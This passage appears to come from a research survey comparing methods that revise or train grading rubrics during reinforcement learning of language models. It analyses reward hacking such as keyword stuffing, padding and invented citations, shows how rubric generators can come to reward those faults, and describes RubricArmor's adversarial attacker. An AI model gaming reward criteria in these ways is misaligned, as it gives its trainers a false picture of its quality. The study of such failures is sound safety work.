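A criterion that the policy has mastered may be deleted or given less weight. In one example, a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points, each under eight words, on why public-key cryptography matters. The policy had learned the format but wrote vague bullets such as "Helps keep systems safe". RLER's rule would delete an added criterion about format at this point. *AMARIS* cut the format criterion's weight from 1.00 to 0.25 and added criteria for naming concrete functions, such as encrypted key exchange. A more general criterion, still weighted 1.00, also requires the right number of bullets, so a response that broke the format would now lose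 1.25 points instead of 2.00.

Three training runs of 400 steps each, on science, medicine and instruction following, produced 3,480 edits to the criteria. Of these edits, 32% changed a criterion's weight, 29% reworded one, 16% created one and 8% deleted one. The list grew from about 20 criteria to 25 in the middle of training, then shrank to 23.

Defensive edits accounted for 52.5% of the first 80 steps and under 9% of the last 80. The average number of criteria aimed at reward hacking rose to 3.80 in the middle of training and fell to 2.05 by the end.

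All six kinds of reward hacking that the researchers tracked became rarer over the same period. Only keyword stuffing, which means inserting expected terms without using them in the reasoning, did not fall steadily. It was the main fault in 12 steps of the first phase, then in 6, 4, 6 and 5 steps of the next four phases. Its small rise began as the number of criteria against hacking started to fall. One would expect such a rise if those criteria were removed too early, but the counts are tiny and the researchers did not test for a connection.

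### Edits that swing back and forth

A rubric editor that uses only the current batch can keep reversing its own changes. For example, it might penalize long answers until the policy becomes too terse, then reward completeness until the answers are long again.

In a medical example, the policy refused to say whether a patient who had missed a dose of amoxicillin should double the next one. According to the stored records, an earlier penalty on refusals had made the policy too direct about dangerous dosing questions, so *AMARIS* limited the new penalty to refusals that offer no next step on clearly low-risk questions. It also added a reward for standard advice that includes warning signs. After the edit, the policy told the patient not to double the dose.

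To measure such swings, the researchers counted reversals, or edits that undid an earlier one within eight steps. A reversal could be a deletion, a merger, or a weight change of at least 0.5 in the opposite direction.

| Reversals | Science | Medicine | Instruction following | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 44 | 39 | 35 | 118 |
| With memory | 27 | 26 | 22 | 75 |

Memory reduced the total number of reversals by 36%, from roughly one every 10 steps to one every 16. The count includes some sensible corrections of bad edits, and it would miss a slow swing over 50 steps.

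Memory also improved the benchmark scores. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and all prompts in a run shared one rubric. GPQA-Diamond is the 198-question science set from the OnlineRubrics results. IFBench tests instruction following, and WritingBench tests writing.

| History available to the editor | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 57.3 |
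| Recent summaries | 40.1 | 35.1 | 35.9 | 58.6 |
| Search of older records | 39.8 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 58.2 |
| Both | 41.1 | 35.6 | 36.4 | 60.4 |

Five evaluations of the same trained model gave GPQA-Diamond scores with a standard deviation of 0.95. The 1.9-point gain from both kinds of memory is twice that, but the 0.3-point difference between them means little. Repeated evaluations of one model don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

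### A better list, or a changing one?

The most informative experiment separates the quality of the final rubric from the effect of changing it during training. It compares four ways of training the same model on the same data:

- **Initial list, fixed:** the policy trains throughout on the rubric written from the first batch.
- **Changing, no memory:** the editor revises the rubric but can't consult earlier steps.
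- **Final list, fixed:** a new policy trains from the start on the rubric that a full run ended with.
- **Changing, with memory:** the full method.

| Benchmark | Initial list, fixed | Changing, no memory | Final list, fixed | Changing, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.9 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 41.2 |
| HealthBench | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
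| InfoBench | 85.1 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| IFBench | 35.2 | 35.3 | 36.1 | 36.3 |
| WritingBench | 57.1 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the full method scored 2.3 points higher than the initial list, and the frozen final list scored 2.0 points higher. Across the seven benchmarks, the frozen list achieved 70% to 100% of the full method's gain. Changing the rubric without memory added at most 0.3 points.

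The remaining advantage of a changing rubric is small, only 0.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, which is less than one question. The full method never scored below the frozen list, either in this comparison or when each prompt had its own rubric (41.5 against 41.2 on GPQA-Diamond). But the benchmarks in each table test the same few trained models, so one lucky training run could raise several scores at once.

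The initial rubric was also easy to improve. In another experiment, the same judge gave each answer one overall score, using a reference answer but no rubric. The policy trained on those scores reached 39.2 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly above the 38.9 reached with the initial rubric. A developer who began with a better rubric might gain less from revising it.

The comparison lacks a fifth run that trains a policy on the final list from the version without memory, kept fixed throughout. GPT-5.4 rated how well each list covered the important ways to succeed or fail. It gave the initial list 6.5 out of 10, the final list without memory 7.7, and the final list with memory 8.6. By this measure, the list improved noticeably even without memory, yet the policy trained on it as it changed hardly gained. Perhaps the good criteria were added too late or kept changing, or perhaps the ratings are a poor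 guide to what helps training.

Fan and Yoon got the opposite result with MetaRubric, where a policy trained from the start on the final rubric did worse than one trained on the original. The two methods change different things, which may explain the disagreement. MetaRubric can't add requirements, so its final rubric mainly reflects the policy's late errors. The final list from *AMARIS* contains new requirements, which can be useful from the first training step.

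The AMARIS result suggests that developers could revise a rubric in one training run and reuse it in later ones. The researchers warn that the final rubric may transfer imperfectly to other model families, which fail in different ways and have different limits.

The comparison can't show whether a frozen list protects against failures specific to one training run. The list came from a run with the same model and data, so it probably covered the faults this model tends to develop. In a second run, the model could still learn a trick that never appeared in the first, and a frozen list can't be updated to cover it. The final list may also have lost criteria against early faults, since four-fifths of the deletions happened in maintenance steps, which were most common late in training.

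Either problem would barely change average benchmark scores. The researchers didn't count specific faults under the frozen list, nor did they run a rubric-free comparison of the trained models' answers. A policy could gain two points on multiple-choice science questions while learning to pad its answers, which none of the seven benchmarks measures.

### Time, tokens and out-of-date rubrics

This analysis takes an average of 676 seconds and 2.7 million tokens per training step, or more than a billion tokens over 400 steps. Reading the individual rollouts accounts for 63% of the time and 86% of the tokens. Choosing and writing the edits takes about half a minute.

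*AMARIS* normally edits the rubric in the background while the judge scores answers with a rubric at most one version old. A run then takes about 80 hours, 5% longer than with a fixed rubric. If every training step waits for the new rubric, a run takes about 146 hours, 92% longer than with a fixed rubric, and uses as many tokens as a run with background editing.

Using a slightly outdated rubric instead of the current one made little difference. The GPQA-Diamond score fell from 41.3 to 41.1, and the WritingBench score rose from 60.0 to 60.4. Updating the rubric less often also had little effect. The GPQA-Diamond score was 41.3 with an update every second step and 40.9 with one every eighth step.

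These averages don't measure how far a new fault spreads before the rubric covers it, but the biases planted in CHERRL give some idea. After the policy discovered one, it usually took tens of steps to spread to most of the answers. A delay of one step therefore probably matters little compared with the time an editor takes to notice the fault.

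## What does a rubric generator learn when it is trained with the policy?

A rubric generator trained with the policy learns to write criteria that give the policy's answers different scores. Whether those criteria also detect faults depends on how the system decides which answer is better. If the system checks answers against something outside the model, such as a known solution, it can reward the generator for criteria that detect real errors. Without such a check, the generator can be rewarded for criteria that separate answers by a trivial difference, or even favour the worse answer.

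In OnlineRubrics, RLER and *AMARIS*, a fixed model writes the criteria. Five other systems train the model that writes the criteria, so it needs its own reward. Two of the five use an outside check. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLCER, which trains on mathematics problems with known answers. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to name one likely failure in each answer, and a separate tool checks the claim.

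The other three can work without known answers: EvoLM (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026, *EVOLM*), EvoRubrics (Ding and colleagues) and RACE (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*).

| System | What earns the generator a reward | Which answer counts as better | Faults it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCER | Criteria that correct solutions tend to meet | The one with the correct result | Bad reasoning that still gets the right result |
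| RLAC | Naming a failure that the tool confirms | The one that passes the check | Omissions, and anything the tool can't check |
| EvoLM | A wider score gap in favour of the preferred answer | In the main run, the more recent one | Faults that grow during training |
| EvoRubrics | A wide spread of scores, plus three other rewards | Neither, as far as the spread is concerned | Faults that its reference rubric omits |
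| RACE | Keeping the order that an earlier rubric gave | The one the earlier rubric scored higher | Faults in answers that the earlier rubric favoured |

The last column is mostly inferred from the reward formulas, because none of the five papers reports adding a known fault to an answer to see whether its score falls.

### Separating answers is not the same as finding faults

A rubric can discriminate between answers without covering the faults in them. It covers a fault if removing that fault from an answer, with nothing else changed, would raise the answer's score. Suppose a policy answers a medical question four times, and the fault is citing a guideline that does not exist:

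| Criterion | What the answers do | Separates them? | Covers the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses headings | Two use headings | Yes | No |
| Cites at least two guidelines | Two do so, by inventing them | Yes | No, it rewards the fault |
| Cites no invented source | All four invent one | No | Yes |
| Cites no invented source | Two invent one | Yes | Yes |

GRPO can learn only from criteria that separate the answers, so it makes sense to reward a generator for writing them. Three of these four cases separate the answers, but only one of those three discourages the fault.

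Ding and colleagues argue that discrimination pushes a generator towards the policy's remaining weaknesses. Once every answer meets a criterion, that criterion no longer separates them, so the generator has to find one on which they still differ. Li and colleagues make a similar argument for pairs in which one answer is known to be better. To widen the gap between them, a criterion has to describe something the better answer does and the worse one doesn't.

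The argument for pairs is sound if the pair is in the right order. Take a correct judge and a criterion of weight $w$ that an answer meets by avoiding some fault. Its effect on the score gap depends on which answer has the fault:

| Where the fault occurs | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Only in the answer labelled worse | $+w$ |
| In both answers, or in neither | 0 |
| Only in the answer labelled better | $-w$ |

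The generator's reward therefore rises when it exposes faults in the answer labelled worse and falls when it exposes faults in the answer labelled better. Exposing a fault that both answers share does not change the reward, and comparing answers in OnlineRubrics had the same weakness.

### Criteria tied to correct answers

RLCER uses one model as both the policy and the rubric generator. As the policy, the model solves a mathematics problem several times. As the generator, it reads the problem and one of the solutions, then proposes criteria for the policy's reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. A separate judge then marks all the solutions on every criterion.

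A criterion is valid if it passes two tests. Meeting it must have a correlation of more than 0.2 with reaching the correct answer, and the solutions must not all get the same mark on it. The generator's reward is the share of its criteria that are valid, plus a point for correct formatting:

$$r_{\text{generator}} = \frac{K_{\text{valid}}}{K} + r_{\text{format}}$$

Only valid criteria affect the policy. It gets +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus between 0 and 1 for meeting the valid criteria. A correct solution therefore earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so no set of criteria can make a wrong solution outscore a correct one.

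Rewarding the generator for criteria that correlate with correct answers protects the result but not the reasoning. If a solution invents a theorem and still reaches the right number, it loses no reward for the fault unless a criterion covers it. A criterion against invented theorems would be valid only if solutions that invent them are also wrong more often. If they are not, the criterion lowers the generator's reward, and the generator learns to stop proposing it. When every solution is correct, no criterion can correlate with correctness, so none can be valid.

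Irrelevant criteria can also count as valid when groups are small. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct, and four of the eight use the word "therefore". If the two are unrelated, there is a 24% chance (17 in 70) that at least three of the correct solutions use the word. In that case, the correlation between using the word and being correct is at least 0.5, and a criterion rewarding "therefore" counts as valid for that problem. Such coincidences should average out over many problems, but each one adds noise to the reward.

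Sheng and colleagues compared RLCER with training on correct answers alone. RLCER raised the average score on three sets of competition problems from 50.6 to 52.4 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 46.4 to 47.3 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Each model scored lower with RLCER on one of seven benchmarks. For the larger model, this was a set of medical questions, where the score fell from 38.3 to 36.5.

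As the generator trained with the validity reward, its criteria became harder to satisfy, and the average correlation between meeting a criterion and answering correctly rose. Without that reward, the correlation stayed flat and the policy met the criteria more and more easily. This is good evidence that a generator can learn which features of reasoning go with correct answers, at least when the answers are already known. The researchers leave open whether the method works in other cases.

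A policy trained only on the criteria, with no direct reward for correct answers, still became more accurate. Its accuracy did not improve when random scores replaced the criteria. But the known answers were still used to decide which criteria counted, so the training depended on them indirectly.

### A critic whose claims are checked

In RLAC, a critic reads one answer and names the criterion it is most likely to fail, such as whether a suspicious date in a biography is correct, instead of writing a full rubric. An outside tool, the validator, checks only that criterion. If the answer fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. The rewards are swapped if it passes.

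The idea comes from treating an answer as good only if it meets every criterion that could apply. Let $R(x, y, c)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $c$, and 0 if not. The product of all these marks is 1 only if none of them is 0, so it equals their minimum:

$$\prod_{c} R(x, y, c) = \min_{c} R(x, y, c)$$

Nobody can check every possible criterion, but a perfect critic would always name one that the answer fails, if there is one. Training then becomes a contest:

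$$\max_{\text{policy}} \; \min_{\text{critic}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y, c)\right]$$

Joint training would cover every failure without a written list if the critic and validator were perfect. A real critic misses some failures, and it is rewarded only for naming those the validator can confirm.

In one experiment, the policy wrote short biographies, and the validator was FactScore, which checks facts against Wikipedia. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 0.653 to 0.889. A method that checked every fact reached 0.867 and made 439,000 checks, while RLAC made 77,000. Both methods were trained and tested with FactScore, so FactScore's own mistakes would not show up in these numbers.

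Wu and colleagues then changed the critic or the validator, using a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Correct facts | False facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| RLAC with random verdicts from the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| RLAC with a critic that doesn't learn | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| RLAC | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

With random verdicts, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training. This shows how much the method depends on its validator.

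The fixed critic produced the highest share of correct facts, partly because the policy stated fewer facts. Omission is an uncovered failure in both versions because the critic can object only to facts that the biography contains. Even so, the policy trained with the learning critic stated more correct facts than before. The researchers prefer that result, but that policy also states one more false fact per biography, so a reader who cares most about accuracy might choose the other one.

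For programming tasks, the critic proposes a test case and the validator checks the program on it. A frozen critic's rate of exposing real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as its tests became minor variations of earlier ones. A critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. The policy trained with the learning critic solved 93.3% of problems on the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 92.1% with the frozen critic and 91.5% before training.

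This method suits facts and programs because a tool can check whether the critic's claims about them are correct. No comparable tool exists for padding, relevance or tone, so nothing could confirm a critic's objections about them.

### When newer answers count as better

EvoLM trains on about 271,000 general prompts without known answers. One 8-billion-parameter model serves as both policy and rubric generator, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge scores the answers. Training alternates between 50 steps for the policy and 50 for the generator.

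The generator writes a rubric $r$ for a prompt, and the judge uses it to score two answers, one of which counts as better. The reward is mostly the gap between the two scores:

$$R = 0.7\,\big(J(y^+, r) - J(y^-, r)\big) + 0.3\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the other one, $J$ is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the judge can read the rubric's format. Li and colleagues build the pairs in three ways:

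- **Temporal contrast:** the current policy's answer counts as better than one it wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier.
- **Inferred question:** the policy reads an answer, guesses which question it was for, and answers its own guess. The original answer counts as better.
- **Rubric-conditioned:** an answer written with the rubric in view counts as better than one written without it.

The paper describes a mixture of all three as the default, but its main result comes from temporal contrast alone. The table compares that result with those from other reward sources. The average covers 12 benchmarks, and RewardBench 2 measures how often the reward source picks the answer labelled best.

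| Source of the reward | Average | HumanEval+ (programming) | AlpacaEval | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that gives a single score | 59.7 | 47.9 | 28.3 | 86.4 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 36.6 |
| Rubrics from the untrained 8B model | 67.5 | 73.7 | 45.9 | 26.2 |
| Generator trained first (inferred question), then frozen | 68.0 | 76.5 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| Generator trained first (rubric-conditioned), then frozen | 68.3 | 80.2 | 35.1 | 46.0 |
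| EvoLM | 69.3 | 86.2 | 42.2 | 46.0 |

EvoLM has the highest average, but most of its lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics comes from one programming benchmark, HumanEval+. Without it, the lead shrinks from 2.6 points to about 0.3. On AlpacaEval, the only one of the 12 benchmarks that tests open-ended writing, EvoLM did worse than either set of untrained rubrics.

The average also seems insensitive to rubric quality. In one variant with a simpler reward, only 23% of the rubrics still had a valid format by the end, yet the policy averaged 69.5. With judges of different sizes, the average ranged from 66.5 to 69.3 with no clear pattern. Differences of a point or two between methods may therefore mean little.

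How well a scorer tells better answers from worse ones on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. The reward model was by far the best at picking the answer labelled best, but it produced the weakest policy. Li and colleagues attribute this to the policy exploiting a fixed reward.

### What EvoLM's criteria look like

Training made the criteria longer and more concrete. Between steps 100 and 1,000, their average length grew from 59 to 112 characters. The share of criteria that were only short labels, such as "Flow and Coherence", fell from 23.5% to 0.3%, and the share that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

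One prompt asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria about the steps of the solution. The trained generator wrote three:

| Criterion, paraphrased | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct maximum area, 144, based on the perimeter of 48 | 0.80 |
| Uses the perimeter and area formulas correctly | 0.15 |
| Explains the steps logically | 0.05 |

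A small judge can look for "144" much more reliably than it can check a proof, as Li and colleagues point out. But putting the expected answer in the rubric mainly reduces judge error. The trained rubric covers no more faults than the untrained one, and all faults other than a wrong answer now share 20% of the weight. The expected answer also comes from the generator, which has the same parameters as the policy. If the model tends to give a wrong answer, it can write that answer into the rubric and then be rewarded for giving it.

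The heavy weighting comes partly from the instructions, which call for two to five criteria and a suggested weight of about 0.8 for a decisive requirement. By the end of training, a rubric had three criteria on average, and the most heavily weighted one carried 64% of the weight. Weights can only be positive, as in OnlineRubrics.

A rubric can also come to cover less during training. For a user overwhelmed by dread, the rubric at step 500 included a criterion against treating the feeling as an illness, with a weight of 0.05. At step 1,000, three broader criteria about coping strategies, possible causes and a supportive tone had replaced the earlier list, and none covered that fault.

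### Could the generator learn to favour a growing fault?

Temporal contrast assumes that the policy improves over time. If the policy is instead developing a fault, the newer answer has more of it but still counts as better. The generator is then rewarded for writing criteria that favour the fault. This is an inference from the reward; Li and colleagues do not test it.

Suppose the policy has begun to pad its answers. For a recent answer and an older, shorter one, the generator proposes two rubrics, both in a valid format:

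| Rubric | Score of newer, padded answer | Score of older answer | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers causes, treatments and risks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51 |
| Includes only what the question needs | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 = 0.02 |

GRPO would make the rubric about coverage more likely and the one about padding less likely. In the next phase, the policy would receive more reward for long answers, so the preferred answers in new pairs would be even longer. If answers grew as fast as in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge medical run, answers 20 to 100 steps apart would differ in length by roughly 160 to 820 characters. Temporal contrast would make this drift visible but label it as progress.

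The ablations (runs that change one part of the method) don't show this happening. Temporal pairs did better than the other two kinds on open-ended writing, where one might expect them to do worse if this were a serious problem. Their AlpacaEval score was 42.2, against 35.5 to 39.0 for the other two kinds used alone. Temporal pairs 100 to 300 steps apart, where drift should be larger, scored 40.3, while those 5 to 20 steps apart scored 35.5. Adding the other two kinds to temporal pairs lowered the overall average from 69.3 to 67.8.

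The wording of the criteria supports the same conclusion. The share containing phrases such as "avoids" or "does not" rose from 6.1% to 19.7%, or from about 0.2 to 0.6 such criteria per rubric. A generator that had learned to excuse every growing fault should not write more prohibitions. However, the published examples mostly repeat limits that the user had already set in the prompt, such as a ban on two particular words, rather than forbidding faults that nobody thought to mention, such as padding or an invented source.

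None of this rules out the problem. The AlpacaEval judge may itself give longer answers higher scores, and the other benchmarks mostly check whether the result is correct. A direct test would track answer length and false claims during training, then check which of the generator's criteria reward them.

### Spread without a direction

EvoRubrics updates the policy and the generator at every step. For each prompt, the policy writes four answers and the generator writes four rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics. A rubric's discrimination reward is the standard deviation of the four answers' scores on that rubric, so it grows as those scores spread out.

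A standard deviation has no sign, as two opposite rubrics show:

| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second best | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Third best | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Worst answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.32 | |

Both rubrics earn the same discrimination reward, although Rubric 2 ranks the answers backwards. If these were the only two rubrics, every answer would average 0.5, so the policy would learn nothing.

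Ding and colleagues add three rewards that should prevent this, and weight all four equally:

- **Diversity** rewards criteria whose wordings differ in meaning, as measured by a language model that turns text into vectors.
- **Alignment** rewards similarity to a fixed reference rubric, which a judge rates from 0 to 10. The references are the physicians' rubrics from HealthBench.
- **Constructiveness** rewards usefulness for revision. The policy revises its answers with the generated rubric in view, and the reward is how much their scores rise on the reference rubric.

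Alignment and constructiveness both steer the generator toward the physicians' reference rubric. Suppose that rubric omits invented sources and the generator adds a criterion against them. The new criterion makes the generated rubric less similar to the reference, and removing an invented source from an answer doesn't raise the answer's reference score, so only discrimination and diversity can reward the addition. The reference rubric therefore protects against bad criteria, but it also gives the generator less reason to add criteria the physicians left out.

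### A rubric that penalizes good advice

One of the paper's examples shows how a criterion can distinguish between answers but score the better one lower. A user asks for the urgent warning signs of severe throat swelling. The generated rubric has 11 criteria, most of them sensible, but it deducts 7 points for listing specific signs such as stridor (noisy breathing caused by a narrowed airway) and 6 points for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. Both weights appear to be negative by mistake.

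The four positive criteria add up to 32 points. An answer that meets all four and includes both pieces of advice scores 19 out of 32, or 0.59, while the same answer without the advice would score 1.00. The two deductions therefore create a large spread in scores, which the discrimination reward would treat like any other spread. The policy would learn to leave out the advice this user needs.

The policy's reward averages four rubrics, so the other three could outweigh such a mistake in one. In the paper's other published example, about diet and ADHD, the weights have sensible signs. Two examples are too few to tell how common the problem is.

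### What happens without the reference rubric

Ding and colleagues also trained a version that never uses the physicians' rubrics. They dropped the alignment reward and used the generated rubric itself to measure improvement after revision. That reward is easier to exploit. A criterion requiring an unusual word would earn a high reward, because hardly any first draft contains the word and every revision can include it.

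The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model. The model learned to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1 before reinforcement learning. HealthBench Hard and RaR-Medicine are scored as a percentage of the available points, MT-Bench from 1 to 10, and FollowBench as the percentage of instructions followed completely.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
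| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
| Imitation only | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.5 | 38.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics without the reference | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.6 | 34.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 53.9 |

Without the reference, the policy kept most of the gain on HealthBench Hard but ended below the untrained model on the other three benchmarks. Most of the drop on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench happened during imitation. Reinforcement learning then reversed the drop in the full version but made it slightly worse without the reference.

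The physicians' own rubrics did no better when they stayed fixed, so a good reference isn't enough by itself. A generator that changed with the policy but stayed close to the reference did best on all four benchmarks among the versions that used reinforcement learning. However, the researchers ran each experiment only once. The judge that scored answers during training also graded the medical benchmarks, so the policy could have learned that judge's mistakes.

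The paper warns that a policy and a generator built on the same model may amplify shared biases, and that the generator may drift towards narrow criteria. Training with the full version took 78% longer than training with fixed rubrics.

### Identical scores under a fixed schedule

RACE starts from a problem with EvoLM's fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues trained their own copy of EvoLM and tested it on 100 fixed prompts. The share of groups in which every answer received the same score was 27% at steps 400 and 600, 29% at step 800 and 44% at step 1,000.

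Their copy may have had weaker rubrics than the original. At step 1,000, 82% of its rubrics had a valid format and 12% of its criteria were only short labels, while Li and colleagues report 99% and 0.3% for the original. EvoLM's original training also discards groups with identical scores and samples more prompts until it has enough groups with different scores, so its problem may have been wasted computation more than wasted updates.

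RACE sorts each group of eight answers before using it:

1. If the scores differ enough, the group trains the policy.
2. If the scores are nearly identical and the answers are too, in both wording and meaning, RACE skips the group.
3. If the scores are nearly identical but the answers differ, RACE blames the rubric. It skips the policy update and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair for training the generator.

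It also replaces the fixed schedule. The policy trains until a running average of about 40% of groups have uniformly high scores. The generator then trains until its reward stops improving. Both thresholds adjust during training, with targets of about 25 steps for the policy and 12 for the generator.

Skipping groups of near-identical answers saves effort, but the generator then never receives examples of a fault that every answer repeats in the same way.

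### Learning to agree with the old rubric

The pairs that train RACE's generator take their order from the rubric that failed to separate them clearly. For each pair, let $m_{\text{old}}$ be the score gap under the old rubric and $m$ the gap under a new one, both measured as the old favourite's score minus the other answer's. The generator's reward is

$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\ 0.05)},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

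where "clip" limits the result to between −1 and 1. A new rubric that reverses the old order gets a negative reward.

Suppose two answers scored 0.95 and 0.90 under the old rubric, and the higher-scoring one cites an invented guideline. Here is what the generator earns for three new rubrics:

| New rubric | Old favourite | Other answer | Gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a minor detail that only the favourite includes | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 | +1 |
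| Leaves the answers level | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalizes the invented guideline | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.20 | −1 |

The rubric with a criterion for the previously missed failure gets the lowest possible reward. The same rubric would have earned +1 if the other answer had contained the invention. The generator can therefore add criteria that support the old ranking, but the reward strongly discourages criteria that would correct it.

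Because of the limit of 1, once a new rubric reproduces the old gap, or reaches 0.05 if the old gap was smaller, widening it further does not increase the reward. The reward therefore encourages a wider gap than the old one only for near-ties, whose order is the least trustworthy because a tiny difference in score may be judge error. In the sample that Chen and colleagues analysed, about 5% of pairs had an old gap below 0.025.

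### Groups where every answer passes

Across RACE's training, all answers in 24.5% of groups received the same score, and this share did not rise over time. In 95.5% of these groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that the criteria had become too easy for the improved policy.

That may be right, but eight good answers can get the same scores as eight answers that share a fault the rubric doesn't cover, and RACE's training loop never evaluates answers without the rubric.

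RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 71.0 for GPT-4.1's rubrics. It beat EvoLM on all eight, by 0.1 to 4.7 points. The RACE figures come from three runs, and the other methods' figures come from earlier reports.

The routing and the flexible schedule both seem to help. Training the policy on every group, including those with nearly identical scores, lowered the average to 70.8, and a fixed schedule lowered it to 71.3. But two other settings of RACE's targets, one with shorter phases and one that skips fewer groups, both gave 71.4, which almost eliminates the lead over EvoLM.

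These eight benchmarks test mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. They leave out AlpacaEval and, like the seven used for *AMARIS*, don't measure padding.

### Do trained rubrics pick the better answer?

Several of these experiments tested the generator separately, by checking whether a judge using its rubrics picks the answer that people or expert rubrics prefer. This reflects fault-finding better than score spread does, because it checks which answer scores higher, not just how much the scores differ. It still doesn't measure coverage, because a rubric can lead the judge to the right answer for one reason and miss every other fault in both answers.

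Li and colleagues took pairs of answers to questions from HealthBench and ResearchQA, a set of research questions with its own rubrics. They checked how often the small judge, using a generated rubric, chose the answer that was better by the benchmark's rubric. EvoLM's generator had not been trained on either set.

| Rubrics from | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 51.0% |
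| The untrained 8B model | 53.0% | 57.2% |
| EvoLM's trained generator | 58.4% | 59.3% |

Training clearly helped on HealthBench, but guessing would get about half of the pairs right. The small judge probably causes some of the remaining errors. On RewardBench 2, EvoLM's rubrics scored 46.0 with that judge and 63.4 with GPT-5.4, while RACE's scored 49.2 and 65.7. Switching to GPT-5.4 raised scores by about 17 points, while changing the training method changed them by only 2 to 3.

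Ding and colleagues tested the rubrics on RubricBench, which has 1,147 pairs of answers with human preferences. Rubrics from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model led the judge to the preferred answer 48.9% of the time. Training with EvoRubrics raised this to 51.9%, and training without the reference rubric raised it to 51.0%, both only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

On the safety questions, the full version picked the preferred answer only 35.0% of the time, up from 28.8% before training, while the version without a reference reached 53.8%. The full version's rubrics usually scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had helped to train the better policy.

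## What helps against failures that nobody has listed yet?

Attacking a rubric before training can expose some of its gaps, and the most realistic attacker is a policy that has already trained on that rubric. Other remedies limit the damage from gaps that nobody finds. They are simpler to add, but most either slow all learning or rely more on the judge's own opinion.

### An attacker with instructions

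Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, repair rubrics before any policy trains on them. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model writes from the prompt alone. It then repeats two steps, for at most seven rounds per prompt:

1. **Attack.** An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the task, and it states what is wrong with the answer. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the stated fault is present and does serious harm.
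2. **Repair.** Another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the attacking answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model approves.

In one example, the first rubric checked only whether the answer named Paris as the capital of France. An answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better:

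| Rubric | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|
| Written in one pass | 70.1% |
| Attacker describes possible faults but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes a full-mark answer with no deliberate fault | 72.8% |
| Full system | 77.1% |

Listing imagined faults helped little, just as Gunjal and colleagues lost nothing by removing model-written pitfalls. The rubrics also stayed short, and on one group of tests their average length grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

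Three policies trained on these rubrics did better than policies trained on four other kinds of model-written rubric in 13 of 15 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 28.9 to 33.6, compared with 30.2 for one-pass rubrics. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since it doesn't show which faults became rarer.

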